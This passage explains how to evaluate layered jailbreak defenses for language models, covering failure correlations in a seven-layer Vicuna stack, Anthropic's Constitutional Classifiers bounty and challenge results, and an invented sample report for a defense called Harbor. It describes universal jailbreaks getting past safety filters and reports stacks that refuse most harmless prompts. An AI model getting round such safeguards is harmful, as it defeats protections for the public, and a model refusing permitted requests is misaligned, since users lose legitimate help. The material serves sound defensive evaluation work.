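If p₁ and p₂ are both 20%, an attack gets past both defenses 4% of the time when failures are independent, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when ρ is 1. The formula applies only when both defenses receive the same prompts, so it doesn't cover correlations from separate attacks.

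Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for a stack of seven layers around Vicuna: a perplexity filter, a simple check for odd tokens, a guard model, two probes, a safety prompt and the wrapper similar to SmoothLLM. When they attacked each layer separately, correlations between layers other than the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no defense had an average correlation of 0.62 because some goals are easier than others, so the correlations between layers do not show that the layers share weaknesses.

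Sending the same 800 prompts to every layer produced a correlation of 1 between the perplexity filter and one of the probes. Neither blocked any prompts, so both returned the same responses Vicuna would have given without a defense. Testing the undefended model on the same prompts reveals such cases.

The attack on the assembled system gave the following results. The prediction is the share of goals on which the attacker beat every layer separately:

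| | Seven layers | Six layers, without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted attack success | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Measured attack success | 2.3% | 57.3% |
| Attack success against the best single layer | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Harmless prompts refused by the best single layer | 26% | 20% |
| Harmless prompts refused by the assembled system | 83% | 82% |

The predictions underestimated attack success by 6.7 to 8.7 points for the four pairs of layers tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. When two runs on an undefended model each succeed on 74% of goals, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67% of goals. The same method would therefore underestimate attack success on an undefended model by seven points.

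The seven layers together refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that none of them refused alone. Interactions between the layers are a better explanation for these refusals, since no search was involved.

A developer deciding whether to add a filter should attack the complete system with and without it, using the same attack budget, and measure how often each version refuses harmless prompts. In this experiment, adding six layers to the guard lowered attack success from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. The extra layers might help more against the attack that got past the guard 19% of the time, so the comparison should include more than one attack.

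### Constitutional Classifiers, tested both ways

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters for a model's input and output. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic tested the first generation in three ways, on versions that differed:

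| Test | System | Result | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 183 active participants over two months | Prototype | No strategy answered all ten questions | About 44% of ordinary traffic |
| Fixed synthetic attacks | Later version for chemical weapons | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Public challenge, 339 participants over one week | Demonstration system for chemical weapons | Four people passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak | Not reported |

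The fixed test was better than most. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attack prompts that used techniques absent from the training data, some of them designed to get around filters. (Anthropic's web page gives the number as 10,000.) However, they chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in the wider collection of prompts, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the thresholds, though not the training.

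No single technique in the fixed test got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. Participants in the public challenge then found a universal jailbreak, after spending about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic doesn't say whether the challenge used the version that had scored 4.4%, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

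The bounty result applies to a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, which few products could tolerate, and it can't simply be assumed to hold for the later version. The prototype also wasn't fully robust, since nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but the filters also added 23.7% to computing costs.

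#### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation. They used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attacks to compare designs, and paid people to attack the complete systems. A high-risk jailbreak in their count answers more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one answers all eight:

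| Version | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two such filters, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

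Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version is the most robust, because its testers found only one high-risk jailbreak, or 0.005 per thousand queries. The final version also faced the fewest queries. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would yield no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The evidence favors the new version over the old one, but doesn't separate it from the two-filter version. (This calculation treats queries as independent, which they aren't, and the underlying model and some of the test conditions also changed between versions.)

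Bounty testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-filter version, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depends on who the testers were as much as on the defense.

The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% of the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the previous design, which refused 0.073%. The final version's clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the computation that the rebuilt filters used.

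### What the fixed suite is still for

An adaptive test takes people, time and many queries, so it makes sense to run the fixed suite first. If stored prompts or unmodified attack algorithms already defeat a defense, the developer can fix or drop it without running an adaptive test. A defense that scores well on the fixed suite still needs the adaptive test.

The fixed suite is also the right tool for catching regressions, old weaknesses that return in a new version. Testers can add each jailbreak they find to the suite, and every later version has to withstand it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past the model's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure is a useful regression score for that one technique.

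Fixed inputs are also needed to compare how often versions of a defense refuse harmless requests and how much delay and computation they add. If two versions receive the same requests, differences in these measures come mostly from the versions themselves. Cunningham and colleagues similarly used stored exchanges to narrow down their designs, but they chose the weights for combining filters on the same data they used for scoring, which inflates the scores of the combined filters.

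### Reporting both results

A report should give the fixed and adaptive scores together and state the attackers, budget and system version for each. It should also describe what the successful attacks achieved, because a success rate counts a minor slip and a complete bypass equally. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. The ratings, which still require someone's judgment, combine into five levels, from informational to critical.

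Here is a results statement for an invented defense called Harbor:

> In September 2026, evaluators tested Harbor 2.1, an input filter and an output filter around the model M-8B, with the settings that customers receive. They used 200 harmful goals and single-turn conversations. Attackers could read the replies but not the model's weights. In the fixed test, the evaluators replayed five published attacks chosen in advance. The most successful one worked on 3% of goals (95% interval: 1% to 6%), compared with 71% without Harbor. In the adaptive test, attackers had Harbor's code and a description of its design. Their best automated search succeeded on 4% of goals within 10 queries per goal, 19% within 100 and 38% within 500 (95% interval: 31% to 45%), and success was still rising at 500. The same search succeeded on 97% of goals without Harbor. In a separate test, 20 paid testers spent 300 hours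 and found two strategies that each worked on more than half of the goals. Two people read every apparent success and a random sample of 200 failures, and the figures include only successes that both confirmed. On 5,000 harmless requests from ordinary users, the system refused 2.1% with Harbor and 1.2% without it. The 3% applies only to the five replayed attacks, and the 38% is a lower bound for attackers with this access and budget. The evaluators did not test automated attacks over several turns, other models or later versions of Harbor.
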